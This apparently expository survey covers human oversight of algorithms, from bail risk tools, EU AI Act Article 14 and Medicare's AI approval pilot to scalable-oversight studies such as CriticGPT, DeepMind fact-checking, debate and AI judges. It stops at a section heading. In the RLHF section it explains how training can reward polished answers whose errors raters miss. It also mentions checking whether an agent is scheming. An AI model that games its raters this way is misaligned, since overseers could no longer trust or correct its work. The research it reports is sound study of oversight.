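Of the 70 people the judge released, 14 missed court. The algorithm's total is 8 plus however many of the ten people in the third row would have missed court, so it is between 8 and 18. The algorithm did better than the judge only if fewer than six of those ten would have missed court.

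A researcher might estimate the missing number from released defendants with similar records. If two in ten of those defendants missed court, the algorithm's total would be 10, below the judge's 14. But the judge may have jailed these ten for reasons that aren't in the records, such as a remark in court about leaving the state, just as Meehl's clinician knew about the broken leg. If seven of the ten would have missed court, the algorithm's total would be 15, worse than the judge's.

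Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided the problem by using differences between judges. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge released 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 missed court. A more lenient judge released 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 missed court. The algorithm then chooses the ten riskiest of these 80 to jail. If seven of the ten had missed court, 11 of the remaining 70 missed it, compared with 14 for the strict judge. Every outcome in this calculation is known, because the algorithm only jails people whom the lenient judge released.

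Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to several hundred thousand cases in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These estimates come from simulations of an algorithm that decides alone, so they don't show what would happen if judges received its advice and could overrule it.

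### Which judges override well

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm recommends release or detention and judges often overrule it. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) there would have been if the algorithm had decided alone and released the same share of defendants. Because they couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, they extrapolated from judges who released more people.

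Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate matters because a judge may overrule the algorithm just to be more lenient or more strict. That choice reflects a difference in values, and it would change the amount of misconduct even if both ranked defendants identically. At the same release rate, a difference in misconduct reflects skill at telling defendants apart.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so these judges were more accurate with the AI than the AI was alone.

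The skilled and less skilled judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

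Skilled judges were much less likely than other judges to have worked in law enforcement, but had similar politics and years of experience. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the reasons for these differences suggestive. The main result also depends on the extrapolation, though it held up under several extrapolation methods and several definitions of misconduct.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at using algorithmic advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. One explanation is that a recommendation changes who gets the blame for a bad outcome. Albright, in *The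 Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without explicit recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA scores a defendant's risk from age and nine facts about criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge chooses between cash bail, which defendants must deposit to be released, and a "signature bond", which requires only a promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases, about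 40% of the total. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge didn't see recommendation | Judge saw recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Random assignment allows a fair comparison even though nobody knows how the defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose each group contains 100 defendants, 80 of whom would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to 60 of those 80 in one group and 63 in the other, the second group has three fewer unnecessary cash bails. The difference would still be three if the true number were 90, as long as it was the same in both groups, and random assignment makes it about the same.

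The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues found only a few cases in which the advice would help, those with very high risk scores. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would have reduced errors by about one percentage point. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis by many of the same researchers, also found little overall effect. It did find some evidence that the advice made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

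The PSA did not decide any cases alone in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for that comparison. Even so, the PSA clearly would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. It would also have made more errors overall for new violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was harsher than the judge too when given the same facts.

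### Why the bail studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions would substantially reduce misconduct, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would do worse than the judge. The studies covered different tools, courts and judges. They also used different measures, which could explain much of the disagreement.

Ben-Michael and colleagues did not hold the release rate constant. About 5% of the defendants in the trial were arrested for a new violent crime. If that figure would have been much the same without cash bail, a rule that sets cash bail for 36% of defendants must be wrong about at least 31% of all defendants, even if it catches everyone who would commit a violent crime. A judge who sets cash bail for 25% could be wrong about as few as 20%. The PSA's recommendations are at a disadvantage because they are stricter, however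 well the scores rank defendants by risk. A county could make the recommendations less strict by raising the score at which the tool recommends cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues partly address this by varying how much an unnecessary cash bail counts compared with a failure to prevent misconduct. The judge was clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as much as a new violent crime. Below these values, the data were inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100.

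Both results could therefore be true. An algorithm could rank defendants better than most judges do, as in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, and still make worse decisions than a judge because someone set its threshold too low. The trial's evidence on whether advice helps is stronger than its evidence on automation because it comes from a direct randomised comparison. The finding on advice also differs from Albright's, since the Wisconsin judge set cash bail about equally often with and without the advice.

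A second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, may help settle the question. *Triage Score* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers had all the information available to the judges, including the written statements police make to justify an arrest. If the data include everything that influenced the judges, the researchers can use released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants who looked the same to the judges would have behaved if released.

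### Testing for knowledge that isn't in the records

The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have had information that the algorithm lacked. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether an expert's decisions contain useful information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data.

The test uses pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical records. Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency department with internal bleeding and the same age, blood pressure and test results. The physician admits one and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to need treatment. If she knew nothing beyond the records, she would admit the right patient in about 50 of 100 such pairs. If she was right in 65, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because the chance of getting at least 65 right by guessing is less than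 one in 500.

A computer randomly swaps the expert's decisions within pairs of cases, calculates how accurate the swapped decisions would have been, and repeats this many times. If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, the expert was using information that isn't in the records. Alur and colleagues applied this test to emergency physicians' decisions about patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract, and found that the physicians used information missing from a standard risk score.

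An expert can pass this test and still be less accurate than the algorithm, because she may misuse information available to both. Alur and colleagues therefore treat passing as a necessary but not sufficient condition for complementarity. A hospital would still need a way to combine the physician's extra information with the algorithm's prediction. The test works less well when records are so detailed that no two cases are alike.

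Selective labels make the test hard to use for bail. If a judge releases one of two similar defendants and jails the other, nobody can learn whether the jailed defendant would have missed court.

### What Article 14 requires

Many laws assume that a person who oversees an AI system will catch its mistakes. The most prominent is the European Union's AI Act, which puts special requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include many used in policing, border control, hiring and the courts, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

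- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The company that supplies the system has to build in the necessary measures where this is technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. If a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where national or EU law considers it disproportionate.

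The European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as policing or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
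| Already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for public authorities, including older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last two rows matter most for courts and welfare agencies, because public authorities' older systems may have until 2030 to comply.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and requires no trial to show that they can catch any. A supplier could provide a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and the overseers might still miss as many errors as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

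### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials may use their own judgement, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume oversight abilities that people mostly lack.

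An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each one without looking closely. Giving officials real discretion doesn't help if they overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases. Policies on "meaningful" oversight require explanations or warn people about over-reliance. But in the experiments Green reviews, explanations often increased trust in wrong advice, and training reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. Green also repeats Bainbridge's point that people can't easily check a system that is better at the job than they are.

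Green also objects that these policies make bad systems easier to adopt and shift the blame when those systems fail. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to buy, sell and use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

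In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if scores do change sentences, the court needs some reason to believe that they change the right ones.

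Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the plan won approval. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone.

The hotline study is the clearest evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges it but gives more weight to the larger number of studies with poor results. The hotline workers had independent information, time to look at it and experience of working without the tool, which many participants in laboratory experiments lacked. The skilled bail judges are another exception, though Green could reply that a policy can't depend on one judge in ten.

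Green cites several places where judges who overruled recommendations mostly did so to detain more people. In the Wisconsin trial, by contrast, when the judge hadn't seen the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the judge was more lenient than the PSA 195 times and stricter 89 times, so following the PSA every time would have meant more cash bail. This supports keeping a judge, but the trial doesn't support using the PSA, because the judge did no better with it than without it.

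Defenders of Article 14 could also reply that it is only one safeguard. Under the Act, oversight is meant to deal mainly with risks that remain after the other requirements are met, and suppliers are responsible for designing systems that people can oversee. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that AI governance specialists don't see oversight as a cure-all, and think it depends on overseers having enough training and authority. This answers part of Green's complaint about blame, but not the complaint about evidence. An agency could gather that evidence fairly cheaply by giving its staff old cases with known outcomes and some deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many of the errors they catch.

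### Medicare's approval pilot

An American programme shows how hard it can be to judge human oversight from outside. On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in six states must get approval before providing certain treatments, and private companies use AI to review the requests. The pilot could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

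Accounts differ on who makes the decisions. Bloomberg Government describes algorithms as determining whether a procedure is medically necessary. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests Algorithms to Streamline Prior Authorization*, the AI helps flag requests, and clinicians have the final say on denials. Both descriptions would be accurate if clinicians nearly always accepted the AI's assessment, which is the kind of oversight that worries Green. But a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that clinicians weren't checking, since the AI might usually be right.

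Critics say the pilot is already harming patients. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for records and published about 1,000 pages, which it says show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm. The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office, which uses data from 16 hospitals in Washington State, describes longer waits for treatment. Both accounts come from opponents of the programme, and complaints alone aren't enough to tell how many denials were wrong. The delays could also come from the new approval requirement, which would take time even if people did all the reviewing. Before the launch, the American College of Physicians had warned of unintended consequences (*CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process*, 2025).

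The effect on spending may be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that relatively few patients use the treatments involved. Most of the spending is for skin substitutes, a type of wound covering, and it has grown mainly because prices have risen, which an approval requirement doesn't directly affect.

All three data faults could distort an evaluation of the pilot. A request with missing paperwork gives the AI the wrong inputs. Money saved is a poor measure of unnecessary treatment avoided, because denying a useful operation also saves money. When a patient goes without a treatment, nobody learns how much it would have helped. Appeals reveal some wrong denials, but only among patients whose doctors have the time to appeal.

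Medicare could learn more by having a second group of clinicians review a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's assessment, as the Wisconsin trial did with judges. But Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the pilot could be repealed after a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

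## Experiments in which people check an AI's answers with AI help

Companies that build AI models also depend on people to catch an AI's mistakes, because they use people's judgements of its answers to train and test it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers that a model gives to the same request. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the company trains the first model to produce more answers like those.

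This training can reward mistakes that people miss. Suppose one answer is correct but plain, and another is polished but contains an error that most raters overlook. The raters will prefer the second, and the model will learn to write answers that look right. As models improve, their mistakes become harder for raters to see.

Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. The help might be a list of possible errors, relevant sources, or a debate between two models. Amplified oversight succeeds only if people with this help catch errors that they and the AI would otherwise have missed.

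### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on realistic work. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. To make training examples, contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and then rated critiques of it, partly on whether the critiques found those bugs. Contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python also wrote critiques, typically taking about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did.

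Other contractors started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These teams of contractor and CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than unaided contractors, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than unaided contractors did, and the teams fell in between. At the same rate of false alarms, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT alone. This is a kind of complementarity, and it came mainly from people removing bad comments rather than finding bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

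CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating. The critiques may have helped people find real errors or convinced them of errors that weren't there, and this comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

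McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better critiques lead to a better model. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was starting to build similar models into its rating process. But in October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

### Sending the least certain sentences to people

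In the CriticGPT teams, a person reviewed every answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, instead combined AI help with selective automation. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers says that false statements by AI are a real safety problem and already hard for people to check, but that facts have a more objective ground truth than preferences do.

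The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The participants were paid raters from Prolific whom the researchers had not selected for skill at fact-checking.

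The AI fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded reports in the wrong format, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of reports with that verdict as its confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 reports, for example, the AI's answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence. These confidence figures were fairly well calibrated.

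In the first wave, 475 people rated sentences without AI help, and their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the five or six ratings for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

Those percentages are enough to work out what happens if the AI decides the other 1,638 sentences and people decide these 280:

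| Who decides the 280 sentences | Right among the 1,638 | Right among the 280 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People without help | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People who see the AI's evidence | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The last row uses a later run, in which raters saw the AI's search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues report 91.3%, which probably differs from the figure in that row because of rounding. Both divisions of the work achieve complementarity. Neither can correct the AI's confident errors, because people never see the sentences the AI is confident about, so even perfect raters would have raised the total only to 93.5%.

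The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI, so the choice probably doesn't explain the whole gain. At about six ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, people would need over 100 hours to rate the 280 sentences, and this would produce about 68 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

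### Which parts of the AI's report to show

Before that run, Jain and colleagues had compared ten displays, showing each to a separate group of 72 people on average. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's report. The figures below are for individual ratings of the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
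|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results and quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. The AI could find the right sources and still reach the wrong verdict, so people could sometimes reach the right answer from the same material. The quotations seem to have mattered, because search results alone made almost no difference (68.7%).

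Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the AI was right, but it also made them over-rely on it, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence, even though the display labelled that confidence "low". The verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning and verdict over-relied on the AI just as much.

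The case for showing only evidence is weaker than the case against showing the full report. Showing only evidence improved accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, which was statistically significant, but it was the only one of nine forms of help to improve overall accuracy. If none of the nine worked, the chance that at least one would look this good would still be nearly one in five. Among raters with the bonus, accuracy was also higher with evidence (72.4% against 68.9%), but not significantly.

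*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers some support from another fact-checking experiment. People followed wrong advice no more often with explanations that quoted the evidence and showed how it affected the AI's verdict than with no explanation. The paper also warns that quotations chosen selectively or taken out of context could be very persuasive. The DeepMind system guaranteed that its quotations were genuine but not that they were representative, which matters more if the AI choosing the evidence might select it to mislead the rater.

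### Two opposed arguments

One group of raters in the DeepMind experiment saw a simple form of debate, consisting of an AI-written case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than those with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. Seeing both sides kept them from relying too much on the AI, but they also lost the benefit of its right answers.

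This was a weak version of debate. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides. The debate display was also twice as long as the next longest, so many raters may have ignored it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a better result for human judges. Their accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. This compares the judges with their own earlier beliefs, so it shows that they learned something from the debate, but not whether they learned more than they would have from a set of quotations or from just reading the AI's answer.

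### Raters with more practice

The gain from evidence, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may be partly due to practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The lower figure came from the first wave, while the run that produced the higher figure was open to everyone who had taken part before.

A later wave allows a fairer comparison because people with and without help rated the sentences during the same period. The AI again decided the cases where its confidence was high.

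| Help for people on the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Every version still beat the AI's 87.7%, but evidence now added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with statements based on Wikipedia, seeing GPT-4o's probability also added only 0.2 points once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about.

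On the 280 sentences, unaided raters' individual ratings were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the wave that compared displays. Practice is a likely reason for the improvement, although weaker raters may also have been less likely to return. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop.

Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" for this reason. A company that tested its display on new raters and never tested it again could make experienced raters worse.

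### Judges who knew that the AI was usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, people saw the AI's answer before trying to check it, unlike the DeepMind raters who saw only evidence and had to reach their own verdict. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers estimated how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research.

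The researchers told the judges that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the judges also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Judges with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. After around 1,700 hours of research, neither group was more accurate than if it had copied GPT-4's answer every time.

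Researching a question made judges more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. That is good evidence only if the search would probably have turned up an error, and a non-expert with 20 minutes may not find one in an answer about surgery. GPT-4's guidance was also poor. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

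These results fit the idea that people check evidence better before they know the AI's verdict. But no group researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so the study can't show how much seeing the answer contributed to the results. The questions were also much harder than most of the DeepMind sentences.

*Confirmation bias* also re-examines a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both the model and people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people were more often right when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. The paper suggests that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

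The suggested strategy can achieve complementarity without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, and the AI is right 75% of the time on both groups of questions. Together they score 80%. But the person catches none of the AI's errors on the questions she can't answer, which are the errors amplified oversight is meant to catch.

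### Larger tests in 2026

Jain co-authored two follow-up studies that tried similar methods on more kinds of task. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 questions on general knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 non-experts took part.

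On the questions used to test combinations, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence scored 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect division would have scored 77.8%. But on the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

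Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each task into smaller ones and giving people the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. For example, when checking a gardening conversation for deception, the AI might produce subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the adviser was behaving suspiciously.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose safety-related tasks on which both people and AI models make mistakes, including judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Across 3,957 items, the majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either was right would have scored 78.0%, which is 12.7 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. People's errors were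 less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

Shi and colleagues then gave people one of two kinds of help. One showed three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The other split the task into parts and already had Gemini's suggested answers filled in where Gemini was confident.

| | Three answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
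|---|---|---|
| People right when the AI was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People right when the AI was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change when the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |

The subtasks made people slightly more accurate overall but much less useful as a check on the AI. On detailed but unsafe plans for AI agents, for example, people were right 89.7% of the time without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it. The study did not treat these comparisons as a clean test of cause and effect, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

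Giving people a list of alternative answers didn't help them much either. On a set of tasks about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found the wrong answer more convincing on its merits.

Shi and colleagues also tested many rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. Even the best rule for each combination of task and method, picked in hindsight, scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The DeepMind fact-checker's confidence had been a better guide, perhaps because a false statement tends to produce conflicting search results, while a model can be consistently wrong about whether another model is lying.

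Neither follow-up tested the DeepMind team's most promising display, which showed evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend trying it next. Until someone does, there is little reason to assume it would work as well on a task where no web page contains the answer.

### Expert raters and doubtful labels

Most of these raters were members of the public doing short paid tasks. Experts might catch more errors, but they might also gain less from AI help, as the practised DeepMind raters did. The best comparison is the CriticGPT study, in which experienced programmers found fewer bugs than the AI.

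In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. This design can be used to measure how many of those errors the experts catch, but not to separate the AI's help from the benefit of a second look, because all 12 saw the AI's scores in the second round. Teaching videos are also very different from the code and scientific arguments that experts would have to check in a more capable AI's work.

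Some of the ground-truth labels in the DeepMind experiments may also be wrong. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but mistakes are most likely among the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure. People judged only about 31 more of these sentences correctly than the AI did. If 16 labels wrongly favoured people over the AI, correcting them would erase that lead. Such errors are plausible because the labels also came from people, who may have read ambiguous sentences the same way the raters did.

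Outside fact-checking, there may be no clear answer to use as a label. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much one experiment reveals about whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Experts could disagree about that even after the larger question is divided into parts. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to obtain as AI improves, which would make it harder to measure whether any form of help works. They still see reasons to keep people involved, including that people's values change.

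## Whether an AI judge can replace the human judge

DeepMind's AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. Human ratings are also slow and expensive, and raters often disagree, so a company might wonder why it should keep paying them. Many developers already use an AI judge, a model that assesses another model's output. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists uses including comparing models, providing the ratings that models learn from, and filtering AI-written training data.

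An AI judge could replace human judges in three ways. It could be right as often as they are, its verdicts could be used in place of human labels to measure how good a model is, or it could serve as an independent check that catches the judged model's mistakes. An AI judge can be more accurate than people and still fail both as a substitute for human labels and as an independent check.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. A judge answers the same questions and marks the model wrong wherever their answers differ.

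| Judge | Right verdicts | Mistakes caught (of 200) | Right answers marked wrong | Model's score according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with unrelated errors | 800 | 160 | 160 | 68% |
| AI with some of the model's blind spots | 800 | 80 | 80 | 84% |
| AI with exactly the model's blind spots | 800 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Person with unrelated errors | 750 | 150 | 200 | 65% |

The three AI judges are equally accurate, but one catches 160 mistakes and another catches none, because it gives the same answers as the model and so approves everything. The person is the least accurate of the four, yet catches nearly twice as many mistakes as the AI that shares some of the model's blind spots. An independent judge also raises false alarms, which someone has to separate from the real mistakes. It can also misjudge the model's overall accuracy. For example, the person would report a score of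 65% for a model that is right 80% of the time.

### Agreement with human raters

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped make AI judges popular. Its questions were mostly open-ended, so a program couldn't check the answers against a key. Instead, a language model picked the better of two answers or scored a single answer. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

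That was an impressive result for 2023, but it measures agreement, which is the same as accuracy only if the people are right. Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the judge has to make. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes another test, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ten levels amounted to only about three: bad, middling and good.

### How an accurate judge can rank models wrongly

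Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a fairly accurate judge can rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Two newer models get the same 80 right and some of the others too, for totals of 85 and 90. The judge marks a model's answer as right if it matches the judge's own. The weaker model matches the judge on the 80 questions and on 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. The stronger model shares only ten mistakes with the judge, so it scores 90, and a perfect model would share none and score 80.

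Real models don't improve quite as neatly, but the problem still appears. Dorner and colleagues had the open model Llama 3 70B judge the ten leading models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The judge was 79% accurate, but its ranking differed greatly from the true one.

A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with them on 85% of each model's answers, all its errors on one model could be in that model's favour, and all its errors on another could be against it. It would then overrate the first model and underrate the second by 15 points each. Without more information, its ranking is reliable only for models more than 30 points apart, but leading models often differ by two or three. In this worst case, a judge would need over 99% agreement to rank such models reliably.

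### How many human labels an AI judge can save

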